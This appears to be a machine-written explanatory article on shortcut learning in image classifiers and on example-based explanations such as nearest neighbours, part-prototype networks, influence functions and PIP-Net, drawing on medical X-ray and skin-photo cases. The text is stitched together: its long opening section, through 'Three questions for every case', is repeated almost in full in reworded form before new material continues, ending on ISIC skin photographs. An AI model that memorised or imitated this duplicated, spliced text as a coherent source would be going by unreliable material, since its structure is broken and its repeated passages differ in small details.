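# Using example-based explanations to find spurious correlations and shortcut learning

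## Shortcuts and explanations by example

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a cue that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, or a network that reads X-rays may rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture. Such a model can score very well on tests and then fail on photos of cows on a beach or X-rays from another hospital. Example-based explanations offer one way to look for shortcuts. They show a person the training examples, or parts of them, that the model treats as similar to the case at hand or as typical of a class, so that the person can check them for irrelevant cues.

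A spurious correlation is a statistical link in a dataset between a cue and a label that does not hold for the task in general. The cue becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it for its predictions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction. Whoever sets the task decides which features are relevant, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind the bird is a spurious cue if the aim is to recognise the bird by its body, but if the aim is to classify habitats, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's body is the spurious one.

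Spurious correlations can come from the world itself or from the way the data were collected. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so even a fair sample of photographs would link them to water backgrounds. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that link would come from how the pictures were gathered, and the signature would be an artefact, a mark left in the data by the collection process. Medical images contain many cues of both sorts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical ink on skin photographs, and chest drains and left-right markers on X-rays, among the features that models have used as shortcuts.

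### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually test a model on data they set aside at random before training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. A test set drawn in the same way contains the same positions, so all three rules pass it. When the shapes were moved around, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

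A medical example shows how large the effect can be. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the Institutes' images alone, so much of the pooled score came from telling the two sources apart.

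The researchers trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from the two sites. This shows only that the cue was available, but the drop in Indiana makes it likely that the pneumonia network used it. Geirhos and colleagues state more firmly that the model had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Zech and colleagues say that they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences between hospitals.

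Ordinary training does not discourage shortcut learning. The model receives images and labels but no information about what makes a label correct, so it tends to use a spurious cue when that cue is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. Bigger datasets do not fix this, since they can contain the same spurious correlation as small ones.

### Nearest neighbours

The survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) groups nearest neighbours, prototypes and influence functions together as example-based explanations. Nearest neighbours are the simplest. A neural network bases its decision on a representation of the input, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training examples whose representations are closest to that of the new input.

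Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, set out the procedure for text, and it works in the same way for images. Run every training example $x_i$ through the network once and store its representation $h_i$, usually from the last layer. Rescale each coordinate by subtracting its mean $\mu$ over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its numbers are large. Do the same for the new input $x'$, and compute

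$$d_i = \lVert \tilde h' - \tilde h_i \rVert^2, \qquad \tilde h = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where a tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero. The $k$ training examples with the smallest $d_i$ are the neighbours.

The method takes little compute and needs no change to the model. Its weakness is that $d_i$ adds up the differences over hundreds of coordinates into a single number. The viewer has to guess whether two X-rays are close together because the hearts have the same shape, because the same scanner took them, or because both have a tag.

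### Part-prototype networks

A part-prototype network classifies images by comparing them with examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the original design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. ProtoPNet scores an image by how closely its patches match learned prototypes, each representing a typical part such as a head or a wing.

The calculation starts with an ordinary image network, which turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector $z$ of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents one patch of the picture. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance between the prototype and every patch, converts each distance into a similarity, and keeps only the largest of the 49 results, a step called max pooling:

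$$g_j(x) = \max_{z}\ \log \frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is small. If it were 0.0001, a perfect match would score 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 would score 0.69. The score falls towards zero as the distance grows. In one of the researchers' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against the prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head. Because of the max pooling, the score does not depend on where in the image the matching patch lies.

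A linear layer then computes the score of class $k$ as $\sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j(x)$, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. Each class has ten prototypes, whose weights start at 1 for their own class and −0.5 for all the others. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies mostly on what it finds in the image and little on what is missing. For example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head added 6.499 to its score, and its wing added 4.392.

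So far a prototype is only a list of numbers that nobody can look at. Projection solves this. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_k} \lVert z - p_j \rVert,$$

where $Z_k$ is the set of all patch vectors from images of class $k$. Every prototype now corresponds to a patch of a real photograph, which a person can inspect. The price in accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points against the same networks without prototypes.

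This design is attractive for finding shortcuts because the prototypes take part in the decision. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, observe that misleading cues, such as text on lung X-rays, end up as prototypes, which a sufficiently expert person can point out. In their example, every picture of a crested auklet in a bird dataset has a blue square on it, and the square becomes a prototype of the species.

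The training objective makes this outcome likely. It rewards prototypes that lie close to some patch in images of their own class and far from every patch in other classes, and a tag that appears on only one class meets those conditions better than most wings do. Chen and colleagues also prune prototypes whose closest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because these usually show background. This removes harmless sky and foliage but would leave a tag confined to one class, so an auditor could still find the tag among the prototypes, and the classifier would still rely on it. Later networks such as PIP-Net follow the same principle but differ in the details. Work on bird photographs has raised doubts about whether the picture of a prototype shows what the prototype responds to.

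### Influence functions

An auditor may want to know which training examples made the model predict as it did, and similarity is only a proxy for this. The direct test would be to remove one example, retrain the model, compare its predictions, and repeat for every example in the training set. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of each removal without retraining, using influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s.

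Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one training example $z$ slightly more weight. The parameters shift in proportion to $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss on $z$ changes with each parameter, and the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how strongly the training set as a whole resists a move in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of $z$ on that test example:

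$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting $z$ changes the test loss by about $-I/n$. If $I$ is negative, the example is helpful, because removing it would make the test prediction worse. Many papers flip the sign so that helpful examples have positive scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. A training-point ranking sorts the training set by this score.

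Koh and Liang show how ranking training examples by influence differs from listing the nearest neighbours, using logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the input features. The influence formula contains the product $x_{\text{test}}\cdot x$, which ranks vectors of equal length in the same order as distance does. Two other factors change that order by giving more weight to examples that the model fits badly and to examples that shift the parameters in a direction few other examples constrain. As a result, an example can be harmful even if its label is right. In a test with handwritten digits, one 7 in the training set made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7, because the two were so different by the model's measure.

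The theory behind influence functions assumes a strictly convex loss, meaning one with a single lowest point, but neural networks do not have such a loss. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) stresses this assumption, along with the cost of inverting the Hessian for a large model. Koh and Liang address both problems by adding a damping term to the Hessian and approximating the product of its inverse and a gradient. On a small image network that had not finished training, their predicted changes in loss still correlated with the real ones at 0.86. That network had 2,616 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical X-ray classifier, so the result is weak support for using the method on one. The method is also slow. Rajani and colleagues report that their neighbour search was roughly 300 times faster on datasets of under 2,000 examples.

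The method can expose a shortcut clearly. Koh and Liang used records of 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to train a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to reveal the problem, since 14 features had larger ones than the feature that marks a child. But when the researchers ranked the training set by influence on one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The problem was easier to find because the data had a column marking children and because Koh and Liang knew which four patients they hoped to find.

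### Top-activating examples

An auditor can also start from the model's internals instead of a prediction. The auditor picks one internal unit, or one direction $v$ in the representation space, computes its activation $a(x) = v \cdot h(x)$ for every image or text in a collection, and looks at the examples with the highest activations. Whatever these examples share is a guess at what the unit or direction detects.

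*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a case of this with chest X-rays. A model that takes both images and text had to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, and one of the concepts that ranked highest in its decisions was named "wiring". The images that activated the concept most strongly showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Doctors attach these to patients they already believe to be ill, so the wires are evidence of a doctor's suspicion rather than of disease itself. The ranking linked the concept to the model's decisions, whereas top-activating examples alone show only what a unit responds to. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to reading such images as prototypes, because a pattern found afterwards may not play the part in the decision that it seems to.

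### Other ways to audit a model

A heatmap, one alternative to example-based explanations, marks the parts of an input that a prediction seems to depend on, based on the model's gradients or on how the prediction changes when the auditor covers parts of the input. It doesn't show which feature of those parts matters, so a bright spot over a lung could mean a lesion or the texture of a particular scanner's images.

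A concept test measures how much a model's predictions depend on a concept, such as "ruler", that the auditor has named and supplied examples of. It doesn't measure dependence on cues that nobody thought to name.

In an intervention test, the auditor adds, removes or masks a cue and measures how the predictions change. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to classifiers trained on whole chest X-rays and found that they did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images of the lungs alone.

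A subgroup audit compares a model's error rates between groups of data, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, but someone must first label which images contain a drain.

### Three questions for every case

Demonstrations of example-based explanation often show a row of pictures with something odd in them. To judge such a demonstration, it helps to ask whether the cue appears in the examples, whether a viewer notices it without being told, and whether anyone has shown that the model depends on it.

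Counting the examples that contain a shortcut is enough to show whether it appears, provided that the researchers did not choose the row of examples for its effect. It is harder to establish whether people would notice the shortcut, because someone who already knows about a hospital tag will readily see it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) base *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* on this difference between known and unknown shortcuts. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a tag. To test how such a person would fare, they recruited 200 people, told a random half of the groups about possible spurious signals, and asked everyone whether they would recommend the model.

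## Shortcuts and explanations by example

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a cue that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is irrelevant to the task. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and a network that reads X-rays may rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Such a model can score very well on tests but fail on a photo of a cow on a beach or an X-ray from another hospital. One way to look for shortcuts is to use example-based explanations, which show a person the training examples, or parts of them, that the model treats as similar to the case at hand or as typical of a class. The person then checks them for features that should not matter.

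A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in a dataset but not for the task in general. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses the cue for its predictions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction. In its account, whoever sets the task decides which input features are relevant, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to recognise the bird by its body, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the body is the spurious cue.

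Spurious correlations come either from the world itself or from the way the data was collected. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so even a fair sample of photographs would contain that link. If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, that link would come from data collection, and the signature would be an artefact, a mark that the collection process left in the data. Medical images contain many misleading cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical ink on skin photographs, and chest drains and left-right markers on X-rays, among the features that models have used as shortcuts.

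### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually test a model on data they set aside at random before training. This test can miss shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a toy example, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. A test set drawn in the same way has the same positions, so all three rules pass it. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

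A medical example illustrates the size of the effect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labeled pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the Institutes' images alone, so part of the pooled score probably came from telling the two sources apart.

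The researchers trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from the two sites. This shows only that the cue was available, but the drop in Indiana makes it likely that the pneumonia network used it. Geirhos and colleagues state more firmly that the model had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Zech and colleagues say that they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences between hospitals.

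Ordinary training does not discourage shortcuts. The model receives images and labels but no information about what makes a label correct, and it tends to rely on the spurious cue when that cue is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. Bigger datasets do not fix this, since a large dataset can contain the same systematic link between cue and label as a small one.

### Nearest neighbours

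*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a survey, groups nearest neighbours, prototypes and influence functions together as methods that explain a decision by reference to other cases. Nearest neighbours are the simplest. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and bases its decision on that list. Similar inputs get similar representations. A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training examples whose representations are closest to that of the new input.

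Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, set out the procedure for text, and it works in the same way for images. Run every training example $x_i$ through the network once and store its representation $h_i$, usually from the last layer. Rescale each coordinate by subtracting its mean $\mu$ over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its numbers are large. Do the same for the new input $x'$, and compute

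$$d_i = \lVert \tilde h' - \tilde h_i \rVert^2, \qquad \tilde h = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The $k$ training examples with the smallest $d_i$ are the neighbours.

The method takes little compute and needs no change to the model. Its weakness is that it adds up the differences over hundreds of coordinates into a single number, $d_i$. The viewer has to guess whether two X-rays are close together because the hearts have the same shape, because the same scanner took them, or because both have a tag.

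### Part-prototype networks

In a part-prototype network, the classifier itself compares images with examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced the original design, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. ProtoPNet scores an image by how closely patches of the image match learned prototypes, each of which stands for a typical part such as a head or a wing.

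The calculation starts with an ordinary image network, which turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector $z$ of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents one patch of the picture. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance between the prototype and every patch, converts each distance into a similarity, and keeps only the largest of the 49 results, a step known as max pooling:

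$$g_j(x) = \max_{z}\ \log \frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is small. If it were 0.0001, a perfect match would score 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 would score 0.69, with the score falling towards zero as the distance grows. In one of the researchers' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against the prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head. Because of the max pooling, the matching patch can be anywhere in the image without changing the score.

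A linear layer then computes the score of class $k$ as $\sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j(x)$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each class has ten prototypes, whose weights start at 1 for their own class and −0.5 for all the others. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that a class's score depends mostly on the parts of the image that match its own prototypes. For a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, the head added 6.499 to the class score and the wing added 4.392.

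So far a prototype is only a list of numbers that nobody can look at. Projection solves this. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_k} \lVert z - p_j \rVert,$$

where $Z_k$ is the set of all patch vectors from images of class $k$. Every prototype now corresponds to a patch of a real photograph, which a person can inspect. The price in accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points against the same networks without prototypes.

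Part-prototype networks are appealing for finding shortcuts because the prototypes take part in the decision. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, observe that misleading cues, such as text on lung X-rays, end up as prototypes, where someone with enough expertise can point them out. In their example, every picture of a crested auklet in a bird dataset has a blue square on it, and the square becomes a prototype of the species.

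The training objective makes this outcome likely. It rewards prototypes that lie close to some patch in images of their own class and far from every patch in other classes, and a tag that appears on only one class meets those criteria better than most wings do. Chen and colleagues also prune prototypes whose closest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because these usually show background. This removes harmless sky and foliage, but a tag confined to one class would remain, so an auditor could still find it and the classifier would still rely on it. Later networks such as PIP-Net use the same principle but differ in the details. Work on bird photographs has raised doubts about whether the picture of a prototype shows what the prototype responds to.

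### Influence functions

An auditor may want to know which training examples made the model predict as it did, and similarity is only a proxy for this. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model without each example in turn and compare the predictions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the result without retraining, using a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s.

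Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one training example $z$ slightly more weight. The parameters shift in proportion to $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss on $z$ changes with each parameter, and the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how strongly the training set as a whole resists a move in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of $z$ on that test example:

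$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting $z$ changes the test loss by about $-I/n$. A negative $I$ therefore marks a helpful example, because removing it would make the test prediction worse. Some papers flip the sign so that helpful examples have positive scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Sorting the training set by score produces a training-point ranking.

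Influence ranks training examples differently from distance, as Koh and Liang show for logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs up the input features. Stripped down, its influence formula is the product $x_{\text{test}}\cdot x$, which for vectors of equal length ranks examples exactly as distance does. The full formula gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly and to examples that pull the parameters in a direction where few others counteract them. As a result, an example can do harm despite having the right label. In a test with handwritten digits, one 7 in the training set made the model less sure that another, very different-looking 7 was a 7.

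The theory behind influence functions assumes a strictly convex loss, meaning one with a single lowest point, but the loss of a neural network is generally not convex. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) identifies this as a problem, along with the computation needed to invert a large model's Hessian. Koh and Liang add a damping term to the Hessian and approximate the product they need without inverting the matrix. On a small image network that had not finished training, their predicted changes in loss still correlated with the real ones at 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical X-ray classifier, so the result is weak support for using the method on one. The method is also much slower than the neighbour search used by Rajani and colleagues, which they found to be roughly 300 times faster on datasets of under 2,000 examples.

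The method can produce striking results. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features per patient. Three of the 24 children under ten in the data had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 features had larger ones than the feature that marks a child. But when the researchers ranked the training patients by their influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients. The cause was easier to find because the data had a column marking children and the researchers knew which four patients they hoped to find.

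### Top-activating examples

Another approach starts from the model's internals instead of a prediction. An auditor picks an internal unit, or a direction $v$ in representation space, and computes its activation $a(x) = v \cdot h(x)$ for every image or text in a collection. The auditor then looks at the examples with the highest activations and uses what they have in common to guess what the unit or direction detects.

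*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes such a case in a model that takes both images and text and had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts that ranked highest in its decisions was named "wiring", and the images that activated it most strongly showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Doctors attach these to patients they already believe to be ill, so the wires are evidence of a doctor's suspicion, not of anything in the anatomy. The ranking linked the concept to the model's decisions, whereas top-activating examples alone show only what a unit responds to. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to treating such images as prototypes, since the images take no part in the model's computation and an explanation built on them may not match how the model decided.

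### Other ways to audit a model

Heatmaps are one of several alternatives to example-based explanations. A heatmap marks the parts of an input on which a prediction seems to depend, based on the model's gradients or on how the prediction changes when the auditor covers parts up. It doesn't show what matters about those parts, so a bright spot over a lung could mean that the prediction depends on a lesion or on the image texture produced by a particular scanner.

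A concept test measures how much a model's predictions depend on a concept, such as "ruler", that the auditor has named and supplied examples of. The result can be clear for that concept, but it provides no information about cues that nobody thought to name.

In an intervention test, the auditor adds, removes or masks a cue and measures how the predictions change. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to classifiers trained on whole chest X-rays. The classifiers did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images of the lungs alone.

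A subgroup audit compares a model's error rates across groups of data, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain. It requires no access to the model's internals, but someone must first record which images contain a drain.

### Three questions for every case

Demonstrations of example-based explanation often consist of a row of pictures with something odd in them. It helps to judge such a row by whether the cue appears in the examples shown, whether a viewer who didn't know about the cue notices it, and whether anyone has shown that the model depends on it.

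Counting can establish whether a cue appears in a row of neighbours, provided that the researchers did not pick the row for its effect. It is harder to establish whether people would notice the cue, because someone who already knows about a hospital tag will spot it easily. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examine this difference between known and unknown shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a tag. To test how such a person would fare, they recruited 200 people, told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, and asked everyone how likely they were to recommend the model. A published row of neighbours cannot replace this test, because readers can usually learn from the caption where to look.

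Some cues can't be spotted by looking at examples. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans, which it did with moderate accuracy. Nobody is likely to find the cue the network used by looking at more X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues measure a model's dependence on a cue with a spurious score. They start with images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They then add the cue to each image and calculate the share that the model moves into that class. They treat a model as reliant on the cue if the score is above 0.85, and as free of it if the score is below 0.1. Newer tools can make subtler changes than pasting in a tag. *RoentMod* describes a generative model that draws a chosen disease into a healthy chest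 X-ray. Existing classifiers then also gave higher probabilities to diseases that nobody had added. Some diseases do occur together, so a doctor needs to judge whether such a rise reflects a shortcut.

### Ten neighbours with a tag

The three questions can easily have different answers. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes. A text tag appears on 10% of all the images but on 90% of one class, so 900 images in that class have the tag and only 100 of the other 9,000 do. An auditor picks a tagged image from the heavily tagged class, asks for its ten nearest neighbours, and finds the tag on at least eight of them. Compared with the 10% rate in the whole dataset, this looks like strong evidence of a shortcut, because ten random images would include eight or more tagged ones only about 4 times in 10 million.

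But neighbours are not a random draw from the dataset. A classifier's training pulls images of the same class together, and *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) goes so far as to make it a minimum requirement that the most similar training example share the class that the model predicted. Suppose that all ten neighbours come from the query's class and that the model ignores the tag completely. Each neighbour then has the tag with probability 0.9, and the chance of at least eight is

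$$45(0.9)^8(0.1)^2 + 10(0.9)^9(0.1) + (0.9)^{10} = 0.19 + 0.39 + 0.35 = 0.93.$$

A model that relied on the tag would raise this to 1 at most. The row of tagged neighbours is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model uses the tag, although it shows a spurious correlation in the data.

A better comparison uses an untagged query from the same class, where one image in ten has no tag. If the model ignores tags, about nine in ten of the query's neighbours should still be tagged. If most are untagged, the representation separates tagged from untagged images. The other remedy is to query with tagged images from a different class, where only about 1.1% of images have tags. Such an image will rarely have even two tagged neighbours if the model ignores the tag, but will tend to fall among tagged images if the model relies on it.

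| Query image | Result to look for | Probability if the model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged, from the heavily tagged class | At least 8 of 10 neighbours tagged | 0.93 |
| Untagged, from the same class | At least 8 of 10 neighbours untagged | 0.0000004 |
| Tagged, from another class | At least 2 of 10 neighbours tagged | 0.005 |

These figures are calculated as if neighbours were independent draws from the query's own class, which real neighbours are not. Tagged images from one clinic may cluster because of other features they share. A model that ignores the tag will also sometimes mistake an image for a member of the tagged class because of other features, and 90% of that image's neighbours will then be tagged. An auditor should therefore run many queries, include untagged images from the query's class for comparison, and finish with an intervention test.

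Adebayo and colleagues likewise advise that, for training-point rankings, the query must contain the suspected cue. This is sound advice, but it only helps an auditor who already suspects a cue. An auditor who doesn't can still compare the ten neighbours with ten random images of the same class. If nearly all twenty contain the tag, it is probably common in that class, and the auditor knows to test whether the model relies on it.

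## Coloured patches on skin photographs and emergency-room views of broken hips

An auditor who suspects nothing in particular could still find a shortcut by reading through everything a model looks for, provided that the list is short and its entries are easy to recognise. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, designed a part-prototype network to produce such a list. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained it on photographs of skin lesions and on X-rays of hips, ankles and other bones. They describe one shortcut in the skin photographs, which they already knew about, and another in the hip X-rays, which they found by looking at the prototypes.

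### How PIP-Net learns its prototypes

ProtoPNet trains each class's prototypes to match patches from images of that class. Nauta and colleagues object that two images of the same class may have no part in common. In their toy example, the children in a clip-art picture are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A network built on the assumption that all happy pictures share a prototype may merge the sun and the dog into one, and a person looking at the matching patches will struggle to work out what that prototype represents.

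PIP-Net avoids this by learning prototypes before it uses any labels. Its image network produces $D$ numbers for each location $(h,w)$ in a grid, one for each possible prototype. PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) notes. A softmax rescales the $D$ numbers at each location so that they add up to 1. The prototypes therefore compete for every patch, and ideally one gets a value near 1 and the others get values near 0. The medical study used a grid of 13 by 13 locations and 768 possible prototypes.

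In the first stage of training, the procedure makes two altered copies of each image that a person would still consider similar. It then rewards the network for assigning the matching patches $z'$ and $z''$ to the same prototype, by minimising

$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right),$$

where the grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns. If both copies of a patch belong entirely to one prototype, the product is 1 and the loss is 0. If each copy belongs half to one prototype and half to another, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A network that assigned every patch of every image to a single prototype would also reach zero, so a second term penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images.

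The second stage brings in the labels. It adjusts the prototypes and learns how much each one counts towards each class:

$$p_d=\max_{h,w}\, z_{h,w,d},\qquad o_k=\sum_d p_d\,\omega_{d,k},\qquad \omega_{d,k}\ge 0.$$

Here $p_d$ measures how clearly prototype $d$ is present anywhere in the image, $\omega_{d,k}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $o_k$ is the score of that class. Because no weight is negative, a prototype can only add evidence for a class, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) points out. Training also pushes most of the weights to zero. The model works like a scoring sheet, adding points to class scores for the patterns it finds. If an image contains none of the patterns, every class scores zero and the model gives no diagnosis.

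For each prototype on the sheet, the auditor looks at the training patches where it is most clearly present. These are top-activating examples of units that take part in the decision. An auditor who objects to a prototype can switch it off by setting its weights to zero. Unlike some methods for forbidding prototypes, this doesn't require retraining the network.

The two stages also help separate artefacts from shortcuts. In the first stage, a tag that looks similar in both copies of an image can get its own prototype even if it is unrelated to the labels. The second-stage weights then show whether the classifier uses it.

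All this depends on people recognising what a prototype's patches have in common. Nauta and colleagues tested this on bird photographs by counting how often a prototype's ten best-matching patches contained the same body part. With the same type of image network, the average was 44% for ProtoPNet and 63% for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's average rose to 92% with a newer type of network, which the medical study also used. But the test covered only birds, whose parts had already been labelled. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, also reports that users often encounter prototypes with no clear meaning.

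### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The skin photographs come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The training set had 16,998 photographs of benign lesions and 2,192 of malignant ones. About half of the benign photographs show bright elliptical patches, which Nauta and colleagues identify as colour calibration charts. None of the malignant photographs have these patches, so every lesion photographed with one in this dataset is benign.

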